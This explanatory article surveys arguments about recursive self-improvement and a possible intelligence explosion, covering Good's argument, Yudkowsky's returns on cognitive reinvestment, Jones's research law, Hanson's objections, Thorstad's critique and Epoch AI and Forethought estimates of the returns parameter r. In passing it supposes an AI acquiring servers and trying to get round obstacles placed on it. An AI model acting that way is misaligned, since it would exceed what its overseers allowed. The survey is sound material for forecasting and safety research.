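# Returns on cognitive reinvestment and the possibility of an intelligence explosion

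## What the question asks, and the condition for acceleration

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines smarter than people design still smarter machines, at an accelerating pace, until they far exceed human ability. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea and gave the standard argument for it in a 1965 article, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an explosion that left human intelligence far behind. Good had already written in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that an explosion "will clearly occur" once people can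 put a machine to work on designing a better one.

Good's premises do not guarantee an explosion. Suppose a machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its designers, its successor improves on it by 5 percent, the next by 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine builds a better one, forever, but the line never gets more than about 21 percent above its starting point. If the gain instead stays at 10 percent, fifty generations multiply the starting ability by more than a hundred. Both lines satisfy Good's premises, so whether an explosion follows depends on how the gains change from one generation to the next and how long each generation takes. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quote Good's "unquestionably" and object that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or the loop runs short of some other input.

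The shrinking percentages come from the philosopher David Chalmers, who came closest to stating the missing assumption before 2013. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) called it the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis could fail if intelligence has a ceiling, if returns diminish, or if smarter systems are not much better designers. Whether it holds also depends on how intelligence is measured. If Good's argument works on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, such as a logarithmic one. However, it is enough that machines of some particular kind can each build a significantly smarter one of the same kind for perhaps a hundred steps, so the thesis need not hold for every possible mind or indefinitely.

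In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers (2012) describes a test of this reasoning suggested by a teacher in one of his audiences. A superteacher is someone who surpasses all existing teachers. Because teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could teach still better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" should follow. This argument has the same form as Good's, but hardly anyone would accept its conclusion. A teacher who is 10 percent better probably does not produce pupils who teach 10 percent better, and the human brain limits what any teacher can achieve. If designing AI is different, the difference must lie in the rate of return. Chalmers called the proportionality thesis the key issue and regretted that none of the 26 commentaries on the original article had concentrated on it.

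### Reinvestment as a quantity

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" for the loop in which AI systems improve the systems that do the improving. His report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) recast the problem as one about returns on cognitive reinvestment, which means using the output of thinking, such as better algorithms or faster and larger hardware, to increase the capacity for further thinking. An AI that rewrites its own code is reinvesting, and so is a population of AIs that designs better chips or earns money to rent more servers. The return is the amount of new capacity gained relative to what was invested. In *"Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" Released*, MIRI presented measuring that return as an open problem in its research programme.

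Yudkowsky narrowed the problem to how fast an agency could improve if it were trying to, leaving out whether governments might stop the process or an AI might prefer to hold back. He also separated the thesis from a general economic speed-up. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson had modelled an economy in which computers run emulations of human brains, so that capital converts freely into skilled labour. World output in that model doubles within months, but nobody in it is smarter than the smartest existing human, so it does not address whether smarter agents could invent still smarter ones. Almost no formal work on that question existed. Anders Sandberg, surveying models of technological acceleration in 2010, had found "a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur".

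Yudkowsky borrowed k from nuclear physics to show what kind of number might decide the matter. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron produces by splitting atoms. A chain reaction grows exponentially if k is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. The first man-made reactor to exceed 1, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks at the University of Chicago, reached k = 1.0006 in December 1942. Its neutron level doubled every two minutes until Enrico Fermi shut it down after twenty-eight minutes, enough time for about fourteen doublings, or a 16,000-fold rise.

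The Chicago pile grew that slowly because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons that fission releases are delayed, emerging only when the fragments of the split atom themselves decay. Counting only the prompt neutrons, which the split releases at once, the pile had k = 0.9946 and could not have sustained itself. It therefore depended on the delayed neutrons, and they set the pace of its growth. A pile with k = 1.0006 from prompt neutrons alone would have doubled every tenth of a second and gone through the same fourteen doublings in a second and a half. At that k, a doubling takes roughly 1,155 generations of neutrons in either pile, so the difference in speed comes entirely from the length of a generation.

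Yudkowsky disclaimed any argument by analogy. An AI seeking capacity might well try to get round an obstacle, whereas uranium does not try to get round a control rod. The arithmetic still carries over, because the speed of growth depends on how long each round of reinvestment takes as well as on the return. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this length the generation time and argues that recent models of AI progress have neglected it. For AI it varies enormously. Redesigning the software scaffold around an existing model can take seconds, developing a better way to train the next model takes months, and replacing the current method of printing chips could take decades.

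### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

The 2013 report sets out three stances on k, each with an argument that someone might find convincing.

When k is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". The argument is that for most interesting tasks in computer science, a steady gain in performance requires exponentially more computing power, and researchers quickly use up the easy discoveries. An AI that puts an amount of work w into improving itself then gets back only log(w). Reinvesting that return as well gives log(w + log(w)), and so on. If w is 1,000 and the logarithms are natural, the first return is 6.908. Adding it to the original 1,000 raises the return to 6.915, and the next round changes that figure by less than 0.00001. In this scenario, a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann accomplish only slightly more than one, and people remain cheaper than machines for most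 skilled thinking.

The series converges, but the argument depends on its units. It counts gains in performance in the same units as the work that produced them, so seven points of improvement add only seven units of work to the original thousand. If seven points of improvement doubled the AI's productivity, the same logarithm would lead to a very different conclusion. This is Chalmers's worry about scales in a different form.

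If k is slightly above 1, the result is "intelligence combustion", a view Yudkowsky roughly attributed to Hanson while noting that Hanson had not confirmed it. The evidence for this view is the world economy. For many decades, billions of intelligent people have made discoveries and reinvested the proceeds, and output has grown roughly exponentially, without collapsing or exploding. On this view, there is no clear reason why moving from biological brains to computers should change that pattern. Any single AI would contribute little next to seven billion people, so progress in AI would depend mostly on the whole economy and little on one system's work on itself. Growth would rise gradually to a higher rate, with world output perhaps doubling every month to a year, and people would have some chance to react.

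The "intelligence explosion" proper needs k well above 1 on short timescales. The argument is that people built up agriculture, science and computing without being able to use the gains to get larger brains, faster neurons or better low-level mental algorithms. An AI could use its gains for exactly those improvements, so its growth should run well above the human curve. Yudkowsky favoured large returns, mainly because of what human evolution suggests. The timescale would be short because an AI can rewrite its software or acquire more servers without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. On this view, by the time those quick gains run out, the AI is clever enough to pursue slower and larger ones.

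None of these arguments includes a measurement of k. Each assumes either that machine self-improvement will resemble hard search problems or economic growth, or that it will escape the limits of the human brain. Yudkowsky proposed writing each stance down as an explicit return-on-investment curve with stated microfoundations, the underlying causes that produce the curve, so that observations could rule out some of the stances.

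### The threshold in growth economics

Most later work took its curve from economics. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a law of motion for technology, an equation that links research effort to the pace of progress. In the notation of Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* it reads:

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ

The left-hand side is the growth rate of A. For AI, A usually stands for software efficiency, or how much useful AI work a fixed amount of computing power yields with current algorithms. E is research effort, meaning the human or automated labour that goes into producing improvements, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how strongly progress responds to more effort at a given moment. Doubling the effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and λ falls below 1 when researchers working in parallel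 duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly further improvements become harder to find. At constant effort, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β.

While people do all the research, a positive β means that progress slows if the number of researchers stays constant. For A to grow at a steady rate, research effort E must grow too, and A then grows λ/β times as fast as E. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, follow earlier economists in calling this ratio, r = λ/β, the returns to research effort. Roughly, it is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

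Now let AI do all the research, on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many automated researchers on the same machines, so E = cA, where c is a constant that reflects the hardware. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

The growth rate now depends on A alone, and it rises with A only if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is above 1. Steady progress requires effort to grow at 1/r times the growth rate of efficiency, and under full automation effort grows at the same rate as efficiency. Effort therefore grows at twice the required rate if r is 2, so progress speeds up, and at half the required rate if r is 0.5, so progress slows.

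Three worked cases show how much turns on this. In each, λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months.

| β | r | Successive doublings (months) | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 … | about 40 months |
| 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 … | 10 years |
| 2 | 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 … | about 1,020 years |

With β at 0.5, the doubling times shrink so fast that, according to the equation, infinitely many doublings fit into about 41 months. With β at 2, efficiency still rises without limit, but only by the same absolute amount each year. An older thought experiment by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff is the extreme case, with β at zero. If computing speed doubles after two years of work and the workers run on the computers, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into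 four years.

A software intelligence explosion is one that better AI software drives by itself while computing hardware stays fixed. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, formally defines it as AI progress that eventually raises its own growth rate at a sustained proportional rate while computing power and human labour stay constant. This excludes a brief spurt or a rise to a higher but constant growth rate. It is also called a "software-only singularity", a term that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) credits to the researcher Tom Davidson. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on software because developers can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, while better hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction.

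Yudkowsky's k is the amount of new capacity that one unit of reinvested capacity yields, whereas r compares two exponents. A constant k slightly above 1 gives ordinary exponential growth, which corresponds to r = 1 in Jones's law. The process dies out if k is below 1, whereas growth only keeps slowing if r is below 1. Both quantities are used to judge whether one round of improvement is more than enough to produce the next. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) combines the two vocabularies, with a "critical" point at which the gain in research productivity outweighs the growing difficulty of further progress, and includes a delay in the loop.

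The weakest assumption in the derivation is E = cA, which, as Epoch AI points out, treats thinking as the only input. If research also needs experiments, and better software does not greatly reduce the resources they require, the simple model overstates the case for an explosion. The equation also treats more researchers as equivalent to better ones. Tadepalli objects that a large enough crowd of first-year computer science students could then outdo a leading AI researcher. This objection could weaken or strengthen the case for an explosion, because copies of a mediocre system may never manage the hardest tasks, but a gain in quality may then be worth more than the equation allows. Cunningham and colleagues handle such complications by adding up the effects of present technology on the rate of improvement through every route. Acceleration sustains itself when a 1 percent rise in A raises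 the absolute rate of improvement by more than 1 percent in total. In the simple model that total is 1 − β + λ percent, so the condition is again that λ exceed β.

No real process will reach infinity in 41 months. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 because computation has physical limits. The minimum time each round takes will probably limit growth sooner. In the example with β at 0.5, the fifth doubling takes three months, about as long as a large training run takes now, and the eleventh would take eleven days. Ord proves that if the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, capability cannot become infinite in finite time, however large the gain per round, though growth can still be faster than exponential. Ord finds it plausible that capability will first grow exponentially at the pace of human research, then at an increasing rate as AI takes over and rounds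 get shorter. Growth would settle into a much faster exponential once rounds can shorten no further, and capability would finally plateau. An intelligence explosion only requires r to stay above 1 long enough for machines to far surpass human ability.

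## Evidence from evolution, chess and computer hardware

In 2013 nobody could observe an AI substantially improving itself, so Yudkowsky looked for evidence in processes that had already turned effort into better thinking or better computers. He listed a dozen observations, which followed different curves. European book production grew faster than exponentially after the printing press was invented, while the number of scientific papers multiplied without progress obviously speeding up. He concluded that no single law governs returns on cognitive investment, and that each case constrains a different part of a larger relationship.

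### Human evolution

Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and use roughly 20 percent of the body's energy. Most of the difference in ability between humans and chimpanzees probably comes from better algorithms for processing information. Organ size changes quickly under selection, so if a bigger brain had been enough, evolution would have produced humans much sooner.

Yudkowsky also inferred from the growth in size that better algorithms had raised the value of each further unit of brain tissue. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same thinking on 19 percent of the body's energy instead of 20. If extra thinking is worth little, the brain should shrink and the saved energy should go elsewhere, such as to the immune system. But the brains of hominids, the human lineage and its extinct relatives, grew. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. For example,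 more efficient lighting can lead people to spend more on light in total. In *New report*, a post announcing the 2013 report, Yudkowsky wrote that the growth is evidence of rising returns in fitness and does not directly measure how intelligence scales with brain size.

A richer diet could also have supplied the energy for a larger brain without any change in the brain's algorithms. And brain size did not keep increasing. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, so selection for size alone cannot have been strong in the recent past.

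The timing of the fossils matters more to Yudkowsky's case. About 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from *Homo sapiens*. If each improvement had needed ten times as much evolution as the one before, the later interval should have been far longer. Yudkowsky admitted that species names are arbitrary markers, but brain size plotted against time also rises in a straight line or slightly faster. He added that diminishing returns should have let other species nearly catch up. Instead, a single species dominates through its intelligence, although none of the millions of poisonous species dominates through its poison.

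Elapsed time is a poor measure of how much selection acted on brains if that selection intensified. Once hominids competed mainly by their wits, the last 1.8 million years might have included as much selection for intelligence as all earlier brain evolution. Yudkowsky answered with two standard results from population genetics. A new mutation whose bearers leave 1 + s times the average number of offspring has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population. In a population of N, it takes about 2·ln(N)/s generations to do so. With s at 3 percent and N at 500,000, the chance is 6 percent and the time is 2 × 13.12 / 0.03, or about 875 generations.

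If a mutation's advantage is a hundred times smaller, its chance of spreading through the whole population falls to 0.06 percent, and the time it takes rises to 87,500 generations. At 20 years per generation, that is 1.75 million years, nearly the whole period since *Homo erectus* appeared. Many mutations can spread at the same time, but one that helps only in the presence of another cannot spread until the other is common. Hominid evolution did not come close to stopping, so the typical gain per successful mutation cannot have become tiny.

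This limit applies to fitness, and nobody can observe the fitness advantages of ancient mutations or the mental improvements behind them. If hominids competed to mate with whoever seemed even slightly cleverer, a very small gain in intelligence could have brought a large gain in offspring. Yudkowsky accepted that cognitive returns could then have shrunk while fitness returns did not. The formulas also leave out how often useful mutations arise. Improvements could have become harder to find because useful mutations grew rarer, even if those that spread remained valuable.

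Human achievements also don't measure the value of a better brain by itself. Much of the gap between people and chimpanzees comes from language, which lets knowledge accumulate across generations, and a species can acquire language only once. Yudkowsky doubted that humans had already achieved most of the gains from sharing knowledge, since they cannot copy skills between brains as computers might. He conceded that growth records alone can hardly confirm or refute such a one-time gain.

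Applying any of this to AI requires a further assumption about engineering. Evolution cannot plan ahead, and it has produced a freely rotating wheel only a handful of times. Yudkowsky therefore expected each level of intelligence to be easier for engineers to reach than it was for evolution. If engineers took 80 years to build a *Homo erectus*-level AI, he would be astonished if reaching *Homo sapiens* took another 90, because evolution made that step in a small fraction of the total time. But engineers could find every stage easier than evolution did and still find the last stage the hardest. Yudkowsky called this possible but improbable, since no observation supports it. The argument also depends on AI passing evolution's milestones in order, but language models wrote essays and computer code well before robots could match an ape's dexterity.

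### Chess programs

Chess players are rated on the Elo scale, where a given gap in points always implies the same expected score. Multiplying a fixed program's computing power by a given factor adds a roughly constant number of points, so linear gains in rating require exponentially more hardware. Whether this looks like evidence for an intelligence fizzle depends on the scale, because every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds by ten, making a linear rise in rating an exponential rise in odds.

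Programs also improved. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of about 2,700. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 on an Intel desktop processor. A player rated 500 points higher than an opponent should score about 95 percent against them. Yudkowsky put Deep Blue's speed at 11.8 billion floating-point operations per second and Rybka's at 2.4 billion, so Rybka appeared to play far better with a fifth of the operations.

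The figure of a fifth is unreliable. The Intel chip's clock ticks 2.4 billion times a second, but its four cores can each perform several operations per tick. A count of floating-point operations also leaves out the custom chess chips that ran much of Deep Blue's search. The two ratings come from different sets of opponents. Even so, a desktop computer was rated far higher than a purpose-built supercomputer, and better software probably explains much of the difference.

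Neither result involves reinvestment, because these chess programs did not write their successors. Estimating r would also require knowing how much human work went into the better software. Yudkowsky noted only that it was small compared with Intel's work on chips. Later researchers tried to estimate that amount for another chess engine, Stockfish.

### Moore's law with the researchers on the chips

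Moore's law originally described the number of transistors that fit on a chip, which has doubled about every two years. Yudkowsky used a version in which computing speed doubles every 18 months. If the researchers who design the chips ran on them, each doubling would take half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's thought experiment. The doublings would take 18 months, 9, 4.5 and so on, adding up to 36 months.

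At seventeen, Yudkowsky asked what would happen to chip progress once AIs running on those chips did the research, and by 2013 he regarded the answer as a hint that progress would speed up. If people who think at a constant speed can keep improving chips, faster researchers should improve them sooner. It would be a strange coincidence if chips became much harder to design just as AI took over the work. But he did not trust the numbers from this extrapolation. The speed at which processors carry out sequential steps had hardly risen since 2004, and fast thinkers would still have to wait for experiments or, in astronomy, for telescope time.

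He also expected an AI to build new chip factories last, because quick returns compound. A gain of 0.1 percent an hour, constantly reinvested, multiplies an investment more than 6,000-fold in a year, far more than a slow project that returns 100-fold over the same year.

The series also wrongly treats past doublings as the product of a constant amount of research. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad finds this mistake in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). He cites an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that the research effort needed to sustain Moore's law rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

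Correcting the mistake changes the result only modestly. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts doubled about 21 times in that period, while effort rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. Under Jones's law, this implies an r of about 5, far above the threshold of 1. With λ at 1, successive doublings would take 18, 10.3, 5.9 months and so on, for a total of about 42 months instead of 36. A more serious problem is that both versions of the calculation ignore experiments and factories.

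### Hanson's objection and the Lucas critique

Robin Hanson rejected this style of argument. He and Yudkowsky had debated it in 2008 in blog posts that were later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson argued that it is far too easy to invent abstractions, such as a difficulty curve for intelligence, that make a remote event look inevitable. He thought an abstraction should prove useful on familiar cases with plenty of data before it is trusted on a case where data are scarce.

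Some psychological evidence supports this caution. People who picture a project in detail tend to predict its completion date less accurately than people who ask how long similar projects took, an approach known as the outside view. Hanson applied it to the largest changes in growth he could find: the arrival of animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. Each began, with little warning, a period of much faster growth. From this pattern he inferred that the next transition would take a few years at most and leave the economy doubling every week to every month. However, he doubted that one small project or machine would get far ahead of everyone else.

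Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build tools that would help it build better tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, years ahead of the industry. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools, and the team broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones.

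Hanson also saw no reason why returns should stay high near the human level. Yudkowsky argued that human thinking has so many visible flaws that an AI could go well beyond it just by correcting them. Hanson replied that people can spot flaws in a mind without knowing how to build one, just as they can notice that a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to build a car.

Yudkowsky's main answer drew on the work of the economist Robert Lucas. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher, but their data came from a period when the US Federal Reserve was trying to restrain inflation. When it later allowed more inflation in an effort to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect inflation, and the old relationship shifted. Lucas argued in 1976 that a relationship observed under one policy may not hold under another, so forecasters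 should model the behaviour that produces it.

Yudkowsky treated Moore's law in the same way, as a record of how quickly human engineers overcame rising difficulties. Different engineers would have progressed at a different rate. Minds that ran a million times faster than ours would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, so it would be odd to expect them to take 18 months to develop their next generation of chips just because we did. The record of economic growth is limited as evidence for the same reason.

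He also objected that everyone who uses the outside view gets a different answer, depending on the comparison they choose. The futurist Ray Kurzweil compared advanced AI with Moore's law, Hanson compared it with farming and industry, and an online commentator compared it with prophecies of a new world, which have never come true. The method works for Christmas shopping because this year's closely resembles last year's, but a change in who does the thinking may not resemble anything that has happened before. A later critic likewise grants in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* that Hanson's growth figures contain a trend, but asks what rule of inference justifies extending it.

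The Lucas critique is a good reason to distrust the old curve, but it does not show how steep the new one will be. Lucas's remedy was to measure the deeper causes, which nobody had done for AI research by 2013. Yudkowsky conceded that his model made only vague, qualitative predictions, so he had not met Hanson's demand for tests on familiar cases.

### More minds or better minds

Hanson's economic model expands the workforce by copying emulated brains. Yudkowsky thought this neglected the best investments. He ranked better-designed minds highest, followed by larger and faster minds, and then a larger number of minds. He put design first because no number of chimpanzees could do the intellectual work of one human. He ranked speed above quantity because some steps must follow others, and because a fast processor can imitate several slow ones, while several slow ones often cannot imitate a fast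 one. He also ranked size above quantity because one large processor can do whatever ten poorly connected fragments can do, and often more. Yudkowsky admitted to "considerable handwaving" here, and Hanson replied that leaving a factor out of a model doesn't imply that it is considered negligible.

In 1999, Kasparov played a chess game over the internet against a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. Kasparov won after 62 moves. The team played far better than its members could have individually, but its size did not make up for poor communication. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions during the game, which substantially weakens this evidence.

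Yudkowsky saw the same weakness in science, where the number of researchers had risen sharply but the world did not seem to have changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He mostly blamed scientific institutions, whose faults an AI might not share. If discoveries have instead become harder to make, the same observation is evidence for a high β, and an AI doing research would face the difficulty too. The historical record does not show which explanation is right.

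Yudkowsky's forecast for AI combines the evolutionary argument with reinvestment. Natural selection increased hominid intelligence from outside, whereas a mind that improves itself can use each gain to help make the next. He therefore predicted "bottleneck or breakthrough", meaning that a self-improving mind would either stall without outside help, as every AI had done by 2013, or enter a fast intelligence explosion. Slow, steady self-improvement would happen only in a narrow range of conditions between the two, and a mind in that range would soon move into an explosion.

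In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky named outcomes that would contradict his view. In one, a crude AI improves itself to the level of a very smart human and then stops. In another, programmers push an AI past that level and its intelligence keeps rising smoothly.

The border may be wider than he thought. With r at 1.1 and λ at 1, an AI that took 12 months to double its efficiency the first time would still need more than six months for the eleventh doubling, after a thousandfold gain. The prediction also concerns an AI working alone. Developers can keep adding computing power and their own ideas, so people and AI together can gradually speed up progress even if the AI alone would stall.

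### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improvement will keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. One of his main reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of pharmaceutical research yielded more than 40 drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount yielded fewer than one. Thorstad argues that even a slow decline in research productivity becomes severe over many cycles of improvement. The r framework already accounts for this decline through β. But under full automation, research effort compounds over the same cycles, so progress can still accelerate.

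The simplest model has no term for bottlenecks, the parts of a process that stay slow, or for physical limits. If 90% of an algorithm's running time can be eliminated but the rest cannot be reduced, the algorithm becomes at most ten times faster. Thorstad's examples of physical limits are overheating circuits and transistors only about ten atoms wide. These limits concern hardware, so they do not directly restrict a software intelligence explosion.

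Thorstad also doubts that more computing power brings proportionate gains in intelligence. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The r calculation avoids part of this objection because it counts how many automated researchers a computer can run, whatever their intelligence. An r above 1 therefore guarantees only faster growth in efficiency, which may or may not produce machines far cleverer than people.

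Thorstad's strongest point is that past growth doesn't show how long growth will last. Chalmers had supported the proportionality thesis by contrasting Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is a single data point from a time when easy discoveries were plentiful. A model published in 1960 closely fitted the accelerating growth of world population and implied an infinite population by 2026, but in 2019 the United Nations projected that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. An r estimated from past research has the same weakness, because it describes only the period the data cover.

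Thorstad concludes that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. This judgement about the burden of proof does not follow from any growth equation. The chip figures suggest that an r above 1 is not extraordinary in itself, but the claim that r stays above 1 through many orders of magnitude is much stronger.

### Three steps towards a formal comparison

Yudkowsky proposed a three-step programme for settling these disputes, which he did not expect more examples to resolve. The first step was to write each position down as an explicit curve. Researchers would define investment and output precisely enough for anyone to calculate the consequences, and record which observations each side thinks rule out which curves. Someone who expects a fizzle, for example, would have to state a curve that fits both hominid evolution and chess.

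Researchers would next put all the positions into a common format, with a table showing which assumptions lead to which outcomes and which observations are hard to reconcile with those assumptions. They would not yet judge which position was most plausible. Finally, they would build one model broad enough to contain something close to the truth. They would start by giving simpler curves more weight, then adjust the weights to fit the historical record and calculate the probability of each outcome.

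Yudkowsky thought that even a successful model would give only a few crude yes-or-no answers, and he warned that macroeconomists still argue after decades of formal modelling. The 2013 report did not carry out any of the steps. Jones's law provides the kind of curve the first step requires, so part of the dispute becomes a question about the sizes of λ and β.

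## Estimates from the history of software research

If research effort and software efficiency both grow at steady rates, r is efficiency's growth rate divided by effort's, and it can be calculated without knowing λ and β separately. For example, if effort grows by 10 percent a year and efficiency by 20 percent, r is about 2. In 2024, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI made the first systematic attempt to estimate r for software.

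### Chess engines and four other fields

The study's best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. The project estimates how many Elo points each update adds, and the study converted those points into the computing time they save. This gave about 255 measurements of efficiency between 2013 and 2024. The study measured research effort by the number of tests of proposed changes that the project completed each day. The best fit had λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, so r was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This is just below the threshold of 1, but the margin of error easily includes values above it.

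Dividing the growth rates gives a very different r of 2.4, since Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and testing by 23 percent. This calculation ignores the fact that progress was slowing. The fitted exponents imply that extra testing raised the pace of progress by about 9 percent a year, while growing difficulty lowered it by about 26 percent.

For each of four other fields, the study had only one average growth rate of efficiency, and it measured effort by the number of people publishing papers. One growth rate cannot determine several unknowns, so the study began with a very broad range of possible values, centred on an r of 1, and gave more weight to those that made the observed growth likely.

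| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Median r | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs that test whether logical conditions can all hold) | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under linear limits) | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

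Only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, and it depends on a very rough growth rate. An earlier paper had found that better algorithms contributed at least as much as better hardware, so the study assumed that algorithms, like hardware under Moore's law, had doubled efficiency every two years.

The study also re-estimated r for the US economy and obtained about 0.25, compared with Bloom and colleagues' estimate of 0.32. Productivity and the number of researchers rose almost in parallel from 1948 to 2014, which makes their effects hard to separate. The study could rule out that research effort had no influence on progress in Stockfish, but it could not do so for US productivity using this measure of research effort. The Stockfish result has its own weakness, because people may have tested more when progress looked promising.

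Epoch AI trusted the Stockfish estimate most because it had detailed records of both effort and efficiency. That estimate of r was slightly below 1, but the less reliable ones were mostly above 1, and hardware had improved alongside software throughout, so Epoch AI drew no firm conclusion about a software intelligence explosion. Stockfish's measure of effort has a related problem because every test uses computing power. Its r therefore describes research with a growing number of experiments, not research on fixed hardware.

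### The case for an r above 1

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, argues that r for AI software may well exceed 1. It starts from Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision and adds a rough calculation for algorithms in general. Their median efficiency on large problems improved by 28 percent a year while the number of US programmers grew by about 7 percent, which implies an r of 4.

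Eth and Davidson also argue that efficiency figures miss much of the progress. Better software makes models more capable as well as more efficient, and developers improve them further after the main training run, for example by giving them tools. Including these gains, they guess that r is between 1 and 4, or between 0.5 and 2 if hardware stops growing.

Davidson and Tom Houlden built a simulation on this work in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They reached their central estimate of r in steps:

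| Consideration | r |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also yields more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer gain access to larger scales of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns decline by 2030 as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

The result is sensitive to judgement at every step. For example, Davidson and Houlden double r to allow for more capable models. Small machine-learning experiments suggested multiplying by 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. With the other steps unchanged, multiplying by 1.7 gives a final r of about 1.0, and multiplying by 2.5 gives about 1.5.

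The simulation draws r from a range of 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three either side of 1.2. About 60 percent of that range, on a logarithmic scale, lies above 1. The estimate that progress has a roughly 60 percent chance of accelerating after full automation comes from this share, so it expresses the authors' uncertainty and is not a measured frequency.

The simulated explosion begins when a company can replace each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Software progress immediately speeds up by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. After that, r determines whether it accelerates further, and r falls as software approaches its limits. In about 60 percent of runs, more than three years of AI progress at the recent pace fit into one year. In about 20 percent, more than ten years do. Allowing for the time needed to train each new model barely changes these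 results, because developers can use some of the efficiency gains to shorten training.

Much of this speed comes from the initial jump and does not require an r above 1. In an example from Forethought, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each later doubling takes about 35 percent longer, yet software still improves roughly thirtyfold within a year. The initial jump is uncertain, as is the distance to the limits of software, which Davidson and Houlden put at anywhere from a millionfold to a 10-quadrillionfold improvement. They call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

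### Problems of measurement

Counting authors is a poor way to measure research effort, since fields borrow from one another. Bloom and colleagues abandoned an attempt to study the falling price of light because the price depended on research into generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, among other things. Language models use residual connections, which carry information past layers of a neural network and became established in computer vision. A count of language researchers misses that work. Counting a wider group usually lowers the measured growth rate of effort, because new fields grow quickly from a small base, and a lower rate raises the estimate of r.

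Chan and colleagues cite newer estimates by Ho and Whitfill, who found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. They calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation if r stayed that high and nothing else held research back. But Ho and Whitfill measured effort by counting papers in each area, so their estimates share the problem of borrowed ideas.

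Efficiency is also hard to measure. The threshold of 1 applies to the efficiency of running AI researchers, but the computer vision figure concerns how efficiently a model can be trained, and the reinforcement learning figure concerns how much experience a system needs. Forethought estimates that a fourfold gain in training efficiency yields a two- to fourfold gain in running efficiency. This adjustment alone could lower r for computer vision from 1.4 to about 1 or less.

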